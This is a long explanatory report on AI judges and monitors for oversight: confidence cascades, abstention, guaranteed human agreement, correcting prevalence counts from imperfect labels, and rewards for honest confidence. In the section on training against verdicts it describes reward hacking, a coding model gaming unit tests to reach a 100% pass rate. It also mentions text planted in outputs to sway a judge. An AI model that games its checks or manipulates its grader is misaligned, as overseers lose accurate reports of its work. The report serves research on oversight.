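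Cascades therefore added little accuracy. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades that started with Jev and used the cheaper fallbacks beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. With the more expensive fallbacks, the largest gain over the best single judge of either price level was 1.7 points. In the main test, the cascades did worse than the best single judge on six of nine datasets when the researchers chose thresholds on half of the texts and scored them on the other half. However, on seven of the nine datasets, a cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost.

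Some of these errors may not be clear mistakes, since on the datasets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The judges may also have used the scale differently from the raters. For essays by English learners, 36% of the human labels were in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models each put at most about 4% there. If the raters followed conventions that the written criteria leave out, escalating to another model won't supply them. Adding the raters' instructions or some example essays might, but nobody has tested this.

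GPT-6 repeated only 15 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench, or 20%, compared with 96%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Rao and Callison-Burch looked only at Jev's most confident errors. But a model can check an answer to a JudgeBench question by working through the problem, and it can't check a rating of an essay's grammar that way. Before building a cascade, an overseer can measure how much the judges' errors overlap by running both on the same labelled cases and counting how many of the weaker judge's errors the stronger one corrects.

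### A cheap text-generating model as the first stage

A cheap language model can also be the first model in a cascade and decide for itself when to call a stronger one. Tang and Zheng therefore recommend this setup as the baseline for any typed decision model that escalates to a stronger model.

*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (Wu and Lim, 2026) compares two systems. In REFLEX, Jev chooses an agent's next step, and a language model takes over when Jev's confidence is low or the agent has to write something. The other system starts with the cheap model Qwen3.8-Flash, which can call the stronger Qwen3.8-Max. Wu and Lim used 100 tasks of their own and 60 from τ²-bench, which simulates conversations between an agent and a user.

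| | Success on own tasks | Success on τ²-bench | Cost per τ²-bench task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model only | 88% | 90.0% | $0.211 |
| Cheap text model first | 87% | 91.7% | $0.041 |
| Jev first (REFLEX) | 95% | 85.0% | $0.057 |

REFLEX did best on the team's own tasks, using about half as many calls to the strong model as the rival cascade. On τ²-bench, the rival was cheaper and succeeded more often, though the difference in success could be due to chance. Jev had little to improve there, because an audit of all 300 runs found no case where an agent chose the wrong action. On this evidence, a typed decision model is worth adding only if the agent often makes wrong choices that the decision model would get right.

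Escalating more cases is not always safer. REFLEX's best success rate, 95%, came at a confidence threshold of 0.5, the lowest of the five tested. At the highest threshold, 0.95, it called the strong model twice as often and its success rate fell to 88%, the same as the strong model alone.

In an outside test of function calls, Jev was also weak at deciding whether to act. It picked the right function 98.4% of the time but was right only 52% of the time about whether to call any function. A threshold of 0.7 would still let some of its wrong calls through.

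### "Undetermined" as an answer

A judge that must answer yes or no may give a probability of 0.5 because the question is hard or because the evidence doesn't settle it. A stronger judge may help with a hard question, but it can't supply missing evidence. A third answer, such as "undetermined", lets the judge report that the evidence is missing, and the judge can be very confident in that answer. For example, a report that a manager approved one new project plainly doesn't establish that the manager approved all of them.

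In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) trained a small classifier to answer YES, NO or TBD ("to be decided"). Most of the training examples were pairs of sentences from existing datasets, labeled YES if the first sentence supported the second, NO if it contradicted it, and TBD if it did neither. On 44,597 test examples, the model was 82.6% accurate. It did worst on TBD, with an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.83 for YES and 0.85 for NO.

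The model answered 20% of the 14,064 cases that should have been TBD, saying YES to 1,729 and NO to 1,143. Its average confidence in those wrong YES answers was 0.74. In one of them, the model read a sentence saying only that an opening might come up and took it as support for a claim that a particular company may have one.

The experiment doesn't show that learning a third class works better than a confidence threshold. When Chandrasekaran removed the TBD option, average F1 over the three classes fell from 0.83 to 0.49, but a model that can't answer TBD scores zero on that class. Discarding the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence raised the three-class model's F1 to 0.86, but only on the cases that remained. A fair test would train a second model on only YES and NO, count its low-confidence answers as TBD, and score both models on all the cases.

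Chow's rule is still needed when the model has a third answer, TBD, because the most probable answer may not have the lowest expected penalty. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.55 to YES, 0.05 to NO and 0.40 to TBD. If the penalty is 40 for a wrong YES and 2 for an unnecessary TBD, the expected penalty is 0.45 × 40 = 18 for answering YES and 0.60 × 2 = 1.2 for answering TBD. The model should therefore defer, even though YES is the most probable answer.

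### Guaranteed agreement with people

Some overseers want a promise that the verdicts they accept will usually match human judgement. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose a confidence threshold λ so that

P(verdict matches the human majority | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee can fail with probability δ, because the threshold depends on which labelled cases are in the sample. With α = δ = 0.1, the overseer can be 90% sure that at least 90% of accepted verdicts match the human majority.

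The method starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, it uses the labelled cases to calculate how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be. If 5 of 100 accepted verdicts disagree with people, the upper bound is about 9%, and the threshold can go lower. If 7 disagree, the bound is about 11.5%, so the method stops and keeps the previous threshold. In a cascade, every judge gets its own threshold, and cases that no judge is confident about get no verdict.

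Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on comparisons of summaries, using 500 labelled comparisons to set the thresholds. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the cascade reached the 90% target in 90.8% of them, as the theory predicts. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts at a confidence of 0.9 or more reached the target in only 42% of splits. The models are now old, but the method works with any judge that makes more errors as its confidence falls.

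The guarantee covers only the cases that get a verdict, which were 56% of the total. A person still has to judge the rest. The guarantee is also only of agreement with people, who can all be wrong about a persuasive falsehood.

The proof assumes that the labelled cases and the new ones are random draws from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting thresholds on replies from some chatbots and applying them to replies from others. The cascade still met its target more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging for an overseer who switches to a similar chatbot, but it gives little reassurance about outputs written to mislead the judge.

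The guarantee is also an average, while Chow's rule applies to each case. Suppose a judge accepts 90 verdicts that are each 98% likely to be right and 10 that are each 60% likely. The average is 94.2%, which meets a 90% target. But if an error has a loss of 40 and a review has a loss of 2, accepting any of those 10 has an expected loss of 16. This is more than the loss from review, so a person should check them.

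### A hiring filter

Jack & Jill, the recruitment company that replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with Jev, uses Jev as the first stage of a live pipeline. For each job, Jev scores 6,000 candidates, and the 2,000 with the highest scores go to a second model for closer review, according to AI Engineer. The cut-off is therefore a fixed number of candidates rather than a probability chosen according to how harmful each kind of error is. Jev's rejections are final, whereas auto mode's second stage rechecks actions that the first would block.

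TypeSafe, which sells Jev, reports a test of Jev and Gemini on the same candidates for 150 jobs. Jev's shortlists included 94.6% of the candidates managers later asked to meet, and Gemini's included 93.9%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Keeping a random third of the candidates would have retained about 33% of those managers asked to meet, so both filters were clearly useful.

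The figures give little information about the 4,000 candidates rejected for each job. Managers can normally ask to meet only people the pipeline has shown them, so someone wrongly rejected by an earlier filter probably wouldn't count as a miss for either model. If managers would have wanted to meet 1% of the rejected candidates, the filter would lose 40 suitable people per job without changing the 94.6%.

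They also don't show whether wrong rejections are more common for some groups. Jack & Jill's *ai sourcing is broken by design*, which predates Jev's release, describes removing sources of bias from candidates' information and running regular fairness audits. But an audit of the shortlist alone can't show how many good candidates from each group the filter rejected. To find out, the company could mix a random sample of rejected candidates into the shortlists and see how many of them managers ask to meet.

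## Estimating how common something is from imperfect labels

An overseer often needs to know how common a behaviour is, such as what share of a chatbot's replies flatter the user. Having a cheap judge label every reply and counting the flags gives the right total only if the judge's false alarms happen to equal its misses. For rare behaviours, false alarms usually far outnumber misses, so the count is too high. Auditors can correct it with a fairly small number of human labels, if people agree on the right labels.

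### Counting causes in police crash reports

Police in Texas write a short narrative about most crashes, and it often contains facts that the official form has no field for, such as that a car skidded on standing water. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used Jev to answer 27 questions about each of 195,857 narratives, 150,000 of them chosen at random. Sixteen of the questions were yes-or-no, such as whether a driver had been drinking. This cost $30, and at that rate all 5 million narratives would cost $774.

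To check the yes-or-no answers, three people trained in transport safety read 400 narratives and judged what each one stated. They had the same definitions as Jev but didn't see its answers. Rafe and Das dropped the few disputed or unclear cases, which left 2,416 human judgments. A random sample would have contained very few doubtful cases, so Rafe and Das selected narratives from across the range of Jev's probabilities and weighted the results to match the random 150,000.

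Averaged over the 16 questions, the right answer was yes in 2.7% of cases, but Jev's average probability of yes was 4.8%. Adding up Jev's probabilities to estimate the number of yes cases would therefore overcount by about 80%.

Counting the answers above 0.5 works better overall. If precision is the share of flags that are correct and recall is the share of true cases flagged, then

flagged share = true share × recall / precision

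With Jev's overall precision of 0.902 and recall of 0.915, the count is only about 1% too high, partly because errors on different questions cancel out.

| Question | Precision | Recall | Count compared with truth | Flags a person must read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver used a phone | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.04 times | 0% |
| Vehicle defect | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.56 times | 0% |
| Driving the wrong way | 0.42 | 0.68 | 1.6 times | 72% |
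| Occupant without a seat belt | 0.29 | 1.00 | 3.4 times | 64% |

The seat-belt figures are rough, because the human sample contained only five true cases.

The last column shows what Rafe and Das call a review budget, the share of flags that a person has to read so that at least 90% of the flags accepted unread are correct. They based it on flags because true cases are so rare that a system that always output "no" would meet most targets for overall accuracy.

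The budget was 0.8% of flags across all questions, but the budget for any one question can be very different from this average. The budget also doesn't measure missed cases. For example, no vehicle-defect flags need review, yet Jev misses 46% of the defects, and a person who reads only flags won't find them.

### Recalibrating the probabilities

Part of the overcount occurs because Jev never returns a probability below 0.01, so its average can't fall below 1%. For pregnancy, the average was 1.18%, although Jev gave only 0.12% of narratives a probability above 0.5.

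Rafe and Das corrected the probabilities with Platt scaling, which replaces each probability p with

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−a − b ln(p / (1 − p))))

The formula uses the values of a and b that best fit the human labels. For all 16 questions together, a was −0.82 and b was 1.63. These values change 0.01 to about 0.0002, 0.50 to 0.31, and 0.90 to 0.94. When Rafe and Das fitted the formula on half of the narratives and tested it on the other half, calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.0231 to 0.0069.

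At the coders' median speed, labeling took each of them about 3.4 hours, which is very little work for a correction that applies to millions of narratives. But five questions had too few true cases to fit a separate correction, and fitting one for vehicle defects made calibration slightly worse. The correction also depends on how common each thing is in Texas, so another state would have to fit its own.

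This check is still necessary with a more accurate model. Claude Fable 5.1 gave more accurate verdicts than Jev (an F1 of 0.967 against 0.908), but its stated probabilities were slightly worse calibrated. GPT-5.6 Sol was about as accurate as Jev, and its calibration error was only 0.0027.

The human labels also help distinguish real cases that the forms missed from errors. The official forms attribute 732 injury or fatal crashes a year to phone use, and the recalibrated narratives add an estimated 1,334. The coders confirmed 90% of the phone-use flags that were missing from the forms, so most of this increase is probably real. They confirmed only 15% of the corresponding seat-belt flags, so most of that increase is Jev's error.

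### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An auditor who knows a judge's error rates can estimate the true rate from the flagged share alone. Let π be the prevalence, or base rate. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate. The flagged share p consists of correct flags and false alarms:

p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives

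p = π × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for π gives

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for AI judges. If a judge flags 8% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, then

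π = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85 ≈ 3.5%

Of 10,000 outputs, about 353 have the behaviour. The judge flags 318 of those and 482 of the rest, for a total of 800 flags, more than twice the true number.

The denominator is zero for a judge that guesses at random, since its flags contain no information about prevalence. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when the denominator is small, the correction becomes unstable and the confidence interval can be very wide.

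### Why rare behaviours are hard to count

The result depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. With 8% of outputs flagged, the formula gives these estimates:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 4.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 3.5% |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 3.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 5.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0% |

At 3.5% prevalence, about 27 outputs lack the behaviour for each one that has it. A small error in specificity therefore moves the estimate about 27 times as far as an equal error in sensitivity.

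Suppose an auditor measures specificity on 200 harmless outputs and finds ten false alarms. The estimate is 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.91 to 0.98. Even if the auditor knows the sensitivity exactly, the prevalence could be anywhere from zero to more than 6%. Measuring specificity to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 harmless outputs.

The problem is much worse for a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 outputs. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 1.09% of outputs, compared with 1.00% if the behaviour never occurs. An auditor who estimates the specificity as 0.991 will calculate a rate of 0.21%, about twice the true rate, and one who estimates it as 0.989 will calculate a negative rate.

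As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the formula gives a negative result whenever the flagged share is below the false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero. This study of scientific peer review used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviewers were similar, and corrected the counts for 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so any flagged share below 3.2% became an estimate of zero. But the specificity is based on three false alarms in 94 pairs, and the actual false positive rate could be from about 0.7% to 9%. The study's confidence intervals allow for this uncertainty and are more informative than an estimate of zero alone.

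When a judge flags nothing, no formula can correct the count. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, and the study concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate. This is slightly too strong, because a count of zero can limit the plausible true rate if we know what share of individual failures the judge catches. If it catches a fifth of them and flags none of 300 outputs, a true rate above 5% is unlikely. But the study measured the share of patterns the judge recognised, so its data don't support such a limit.

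Comparing two groups is easier than measuring either one. If the judge has the same error rates in both, the false-alarm term cancels when one flagged share is subtracted from the other, as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows for a classifier used in drug discovery. The measured difference is still too small, because it equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With the judge above, a behaviour that doubles from 2% to 4% raises the flagged share only from 6.7% to 8.4%. Without the correction, an auditor would see a rise but badly underestimate it.

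### Adding a random sample of human labels

An auditor can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them in the Rogan-Gladen correction only if those rates stay the same on the new outputs. When the outputs come from different models, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls this condition judge invariance, and it often fails. For example, the judge Jev agreed with people noticeably less about replies from GPT-3.5 than it did overall.

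Prediction-powered inference avoids this assumption by using new human labels for each audit. People label a random sample of the outputs in question, and the auditor combines their labels with the judge's labels for everything. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* applies a refined version called PPI++ to AI judges:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

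The number λ controls how much the judge's labels count. Suppose a judge flags 8% of 100,000 transcripts. In a random sample of 500, people find the behaviour in 4% and the judge flags 9%. The sample evidently contains slightly more suspicious transcripts than the whole set, so the human figure of 4% is probably too high. With λ = 0.4, the estimate is 4% + 0.4 × (8% − 9%) = 3.6%.

The original method sets λ to 1, which can be worse than ignoring the judge. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and a true prevalence of 3.5%, the standard errors with 500 human labels are:

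| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone (λ = 0) | 0.83 points |
| Full use of the judge (λ = 1) | 1.00 points |
| Best mix (λ ≈ 0.4) | 0.67 points |

Most of this judge's flags are false alarms, so giving them full weight adds more noise than it removes. With the best weighting, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 750 human labels alone. The gain is worthwhile, but 100,000 machine labels are a poor substitute for human labels when the behaviour is rare.

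Prediction-powered inference works even with a biased judge, because the human-labeled sample measures the bias. But that sample must be random. If reviewers choose transcripts that look interesting, the rate in the sample will be too high and the formula won't correct it.

Several recent papers adapt these methods to AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval to the Rogan-Gladen estimate and a way to choose which cases people should label to narrow it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes two ways to estimate a model's failure rate. One is the Rogan-Gladen estimate, and the other takes an average based on the judge's labels and adds a correction from human labels.

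### How the choice of judge changes the conclusion

An auditor's choice of model and prompt can also decide the result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from published social-science datasets, with several prompts for each task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if human labels for the same texts led to a different one.

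GPT-4o, the best model tested, found a statistically significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none, and it missed 32% of the differences they did show. The combined error rate, which weights hypotheses with and without a real difference equally, was 31% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the smallest models.

Someone who wanted a particular result could often get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 70%. For 68% of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction.

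These figures don't measure error rates in published research, because the team constructed the hypotheses itself, about half of them by splitting texts by whether they contained a keyword. The human results also have sampling error, and the models are now old. But high accuracy only partly protected against errors. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.96 led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

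An AI company that reports how often its model misbehaves shouldn't choose the judge after seeing the results. Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing the models and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tested. An outside auditor could also rerun the count with a few other reasonable prompts and check whether the conclusion holds.

The team tested corrections as well, including design-based supervised learning. It extends the idea behind prediction-powered inference to regressions and to samples in which some texts have a higher chance of human review. For each text that a person labels, the corrected value is

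judge's label + (human label − judge's label) / probability of human review

For all other texts, the corrected value is the judge's label. Suppose people review one in ten flagged transcripts and one in 500 unflagged ones. If they find a missed case among the unflagged transcripts, its corrected value is 0 + (1 − 0) × 500 = 500, because it stands for about 500 unread transcripts. The corrected values look strange individually, but their average is right if the review probabilities are known and none is zero. Rafe and Das couldn't calculate these probabilities for their selection method, so their weights depend on an extra assumption about which narratives the coders read.

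Baumann and colleagues found that this correction greatly reduced false discoveries but made real differences harder to detect. A related method cut false discoveries to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. Overall, using 1,000 human labels and no machine labels worked best, with an error rate of about 20%.

That comparison was somewhat unfavourable to machine labels because no task had more than 10,000 texts, so 1,000 human labels covered at least a tenth of the data. Machine labels can improve the estimate more in an audit of millions of conversations, especially when the judge is accurate. But an auditor should still check that the combined estimate is more precise than the one from human labels alone.

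### A new check for each concept

A judge that works well for one concept can fail on another. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared Jev with 19 language models on 18 labelling tasks. Ibrahim and Zaki had predicted that Jev would be unusually badly calibrated on features of Indian English dialect, but its calibration error there was 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models compared on that task.

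On empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev's calibration error was 0.538. It labeled 78% of the texts with a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38% of those labels were right. An auditor who had checked Jev on dialect and then trusted its high-confidence labels on empathy would have accepted mostly wrong answers.

All 19 language models did worse than random guessing on empathy, with a macro-F1 of at most 31.4 compared with 33.3. A small model that earlier researchers had trained on the human labels scored 71.6, so the labels follow a pattern. The most likely explanation is that the raters applied conventions that the written question doesn't convey.

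None of the five task features that Ibrahim and Zaki examined, such as text length and the number of options, reliably predicted where Jev would fall behind. They recommend collecting a small set of human labels for each concept before relying on a confidence threshold. Jev labelled all 7,977 texts for $0.21, so human labels will account for nearly all the cost of such an audit.

### When informed people disagree

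These corrections all treat the human label as the truth. That is reasonable for a question such as whether a police report mentions alcohol, and the crash coders agreed on 99% of cases. But Rafe and Das dropped cases that were disputed or unclear. If Jev had been wrong on all of them, the overall review budget would have risen from 0.8% of flags to 6.9%. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which the human raters disagreed, so both studies mostly measure performance on clear cases.

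Many behaviours that matter for AI oversight, such as flattery or toxicity, have fewer clear cases. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of the paper by Guerdan and colleagues, uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one label is reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues show how forcing a single label on such cases affects an audit's count. Let t be the share who tick "toxic", and let β be the probability that someone who ticked another option would also have accepted "toxic". Without rater errors, the share who find "toxic" reasonable is

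t + β(1 − t)

If 40 of 100 raters tick "toxic" and β is 0.3, the share who accept the label is 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.58. With a 50% threshold, an auditor who counts ticks would class the comment as harmless, while an auditor who counts everyone who accepts the label would class it as toxic. At this value of β, the second auditor would class a comment as toxic once about 29% of raters tick the box. Two audits of the same comments could therefore report very different prevalences even if no rater or judge made a mistake.

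The value of β also affects which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared five older models on Civil Comments, a dataset of toxicity ratings. When they assumed β was zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same allow-or-suppress decisions as people for 61% of comments, and Mistral Small for 6%. When they assumed β was 0.3, the figures were 55% for Claude and 84% for Mistral. Claude ranked first both times on the usual test, agreement with the majority label. Nobody knows the true value of β for this dataset, because the raters could give only one answer.

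Prediction-powered inference can't solve this problem, because it moves the estimate towards whatever the human labels measure. If those labels record only ticks, the corrected figure is a precise estimate of how often most raters tick "toxic", which may be far from the share of comments that most raters would accept as toxic. More labels of the same kind narrow the confidence interval but don't reduce that difference.

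A better approach is to let raters select every label they find reasonable and to report the disputed cases separately. Suppose raters find that, of 1,000 replies, 30 are plainly flattering, 900 are plainly not, and 70 could be read either way. The auditor can report that 3% are clearly flattering and another 7% arguably are. Dropping the disputed replies would give 3.2% and hide the fact that they outnumber the clearly flattering ones. Making raters choose one label for every reply could give any figure from 3% to 10%, depending on how they resolve their doubts, so a small change in their instructions could look like a change in the chatbot's behavior.

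## Training a model against a right-or-wrong verdict

An audit counts verdicts without changing the model, but when developers use verdicts as rewards in training, the model changes to get more reward. Outputs with the same verdict get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the better ones, and a verdict that was a reliable sign of quality can become unreliable. Guessing is the clearest example, because right-or-wrong grading rewards it. In tests, adding a reward for honest confidence made models much less overconfident, but models can also learn to do what they predict their grader will reward, even when developers want something else.

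Suppose a coding model attempts 1,000 tasks, and a set of tests passes or fails each patch. The model solves 600 tasks, and those patches all pass. Of the 400 wrong patches, 20 also pass because the tests miss the fault, so 97% of passing patches are correct. The developer then rewards the model for passing. On tasks it can't solve, the model may learn to return exactly the outputs the tests check for. The pass rate would then rise from 62% to 100%, but still only 600 patches would be correct.

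Other weaknesses in a verdict can lead to the same problem. Training can reward a model for using cues in the answer options, or for matching an option's name instead of its definition. Text planted in an output can also shift a judge's verdict.

### Producing answers and checking them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models state plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

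The first half of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. It links writing valid answers to a yes-or-no question, "Is this output valid?" Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. In a test with equal numbers of valid texts from the training distribution and randomly chosen errors, we can use the language model as a classifier. We call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

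error rate when writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model and the training distribution produce texts above the threshold.

The proof adds the model errors implied by each kind of misclassification. If the classifier accepts a share a of all errors, each of those errors has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a share a of the model's output. If the classifier rejects a share b of valid training texts, the share of the model's output that falls below the threshold is within δ of b. Valid texts below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest of the output below the threshold is errors. The model's error rate is therefore at least a + b − |V|/|E| − δ, where a + b is twice the misclassification rate.

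A question asking for a birthday in a fixed format has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If a model misclassifies 10% of cases, the share of its replies that are wrong will be at least 19.5% minus δ. Pretraining should keep δ small, for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be calibrated.

Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard to classify. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Other errors come from a weak model rather than missing facts. Across ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 correctly counted one.

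The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors; false training data should make the model produce more errors. Hallucination still isn't inevitable, since a system that answers from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would make no errors. Such a system would have a large δ because it wouldn't reproduce the distribution of its training text. The theorem concerns a classifier built from the model's own probabilities, so a separate checker with access to better information could still catch the errors.

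### Why guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but right-or-wrong grading gives that reply no credit. A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model can never raise its average score by abstaining.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one model answers "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 12 right. Ordinary grading gives the model that abstains 60 points and the one that guesses 72. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the model that abstains still gets 60, but the one that guesses gets 72 − 3 × 28 = −12.

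With that penalty, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. In general, if a wrong answer costs c, answering beats abstaining when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, so p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is c = 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose choosing a confidence target t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. (They list a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) They want existing benchmarks to state the target in each question's instructions. A model can then follow the same policy for every target, answering when its confidence exceeds the stated number. If the target is hidden, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bolder one under others.

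"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included SWE-bench, which tests whether a software patch passes its unit tests. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its grading guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains invented facts.

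This half of the argument needs more assumptions than the theorem does. Developers have to select or train models by these scores, and a model has to have some signal of when it is likely to be wrong. Both are plausible, but Kalai and colleagues argue from theory and the list of benchmarks, without an experiment in which different scoring changed a model's behaviour. A developer can also reward abstention in its own training, however public benchmarks are scored. Kalai and colleagues would answer that such a model scores worse on the main leaderboards. That gives developers a reason to tolerate guessing, but it doesn't establish how much of today's hallucination comes from that incentive.

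*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) raises another objection, that penalties don't reflect how a model spreads its uncertainty. Suppose two models each give the same wrong answer a probability of 0.5. The first puts the remaining 0.5 on other wrong answers, and the second puts it on "I don't know". If a benchmark grades only one answer from each model and both give that wrong answer, they lose the same number of points, although the second model is less likely to mislead someone who asks again.

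Kalai and colleagues also concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories. Under a fixed penalty, a wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose lose the same number of points, and a biography with one small mistake counts as an error just like one full of invented facts.

One experiment suggests that penalizing wrong answers adds little when the ordinary training loss already discourages overconfidence. Geuter and colleagues trained an output layer for a small decision model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Accuracy was 0.9 percentage points higher than with the standard loss, with a margin of error of the same size. After temperature scaling, calibration error (ECE) was about the same, at 0.094 against 0.092. The experiment is weak evidence about reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong verdicts, where nothing discourages overconfidence.

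### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the reward for a right answer but also make the model state its confidence, q, and subtract a Brier penalty. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

For an answer that has a 30% chance of being right, the model's stated confidence changes the reward as follows.

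| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.40 |

If p is the true chance of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model earns the most for any given answer by reporting its confidence honestly. It then receives p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore can't gain by giving a worse answer whose chance of being right is easier to estimate.

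A reward for calibration alone wouldn't have this property. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state zero confidence and receive a perfect score. Adding the reward for correctness fixes this with the Brier penalty, but not with the logarithmic one, which grows without limit as a confident answer turns out wrong. With the logarithmic penalty, an honest answer earns on average

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

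which is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model would do better to give one whenever it was less than 65% sure.

Under the Brier reward, the model can still benefit from guessing, since a guess with a 30% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.09 if the model reports 30% confidence. But the reward also encourages the model to report that low confidence, which lets the overseer decide whether to use the guess.

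Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They also tested the model on six datasets they hadn't used in training.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
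|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on right-or-wrong verdicts was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions. Its calibration error was also 0.37, the same as if its confidence were 100% on every answer. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

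The Brier penalty improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Telling the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even without that reasoning.

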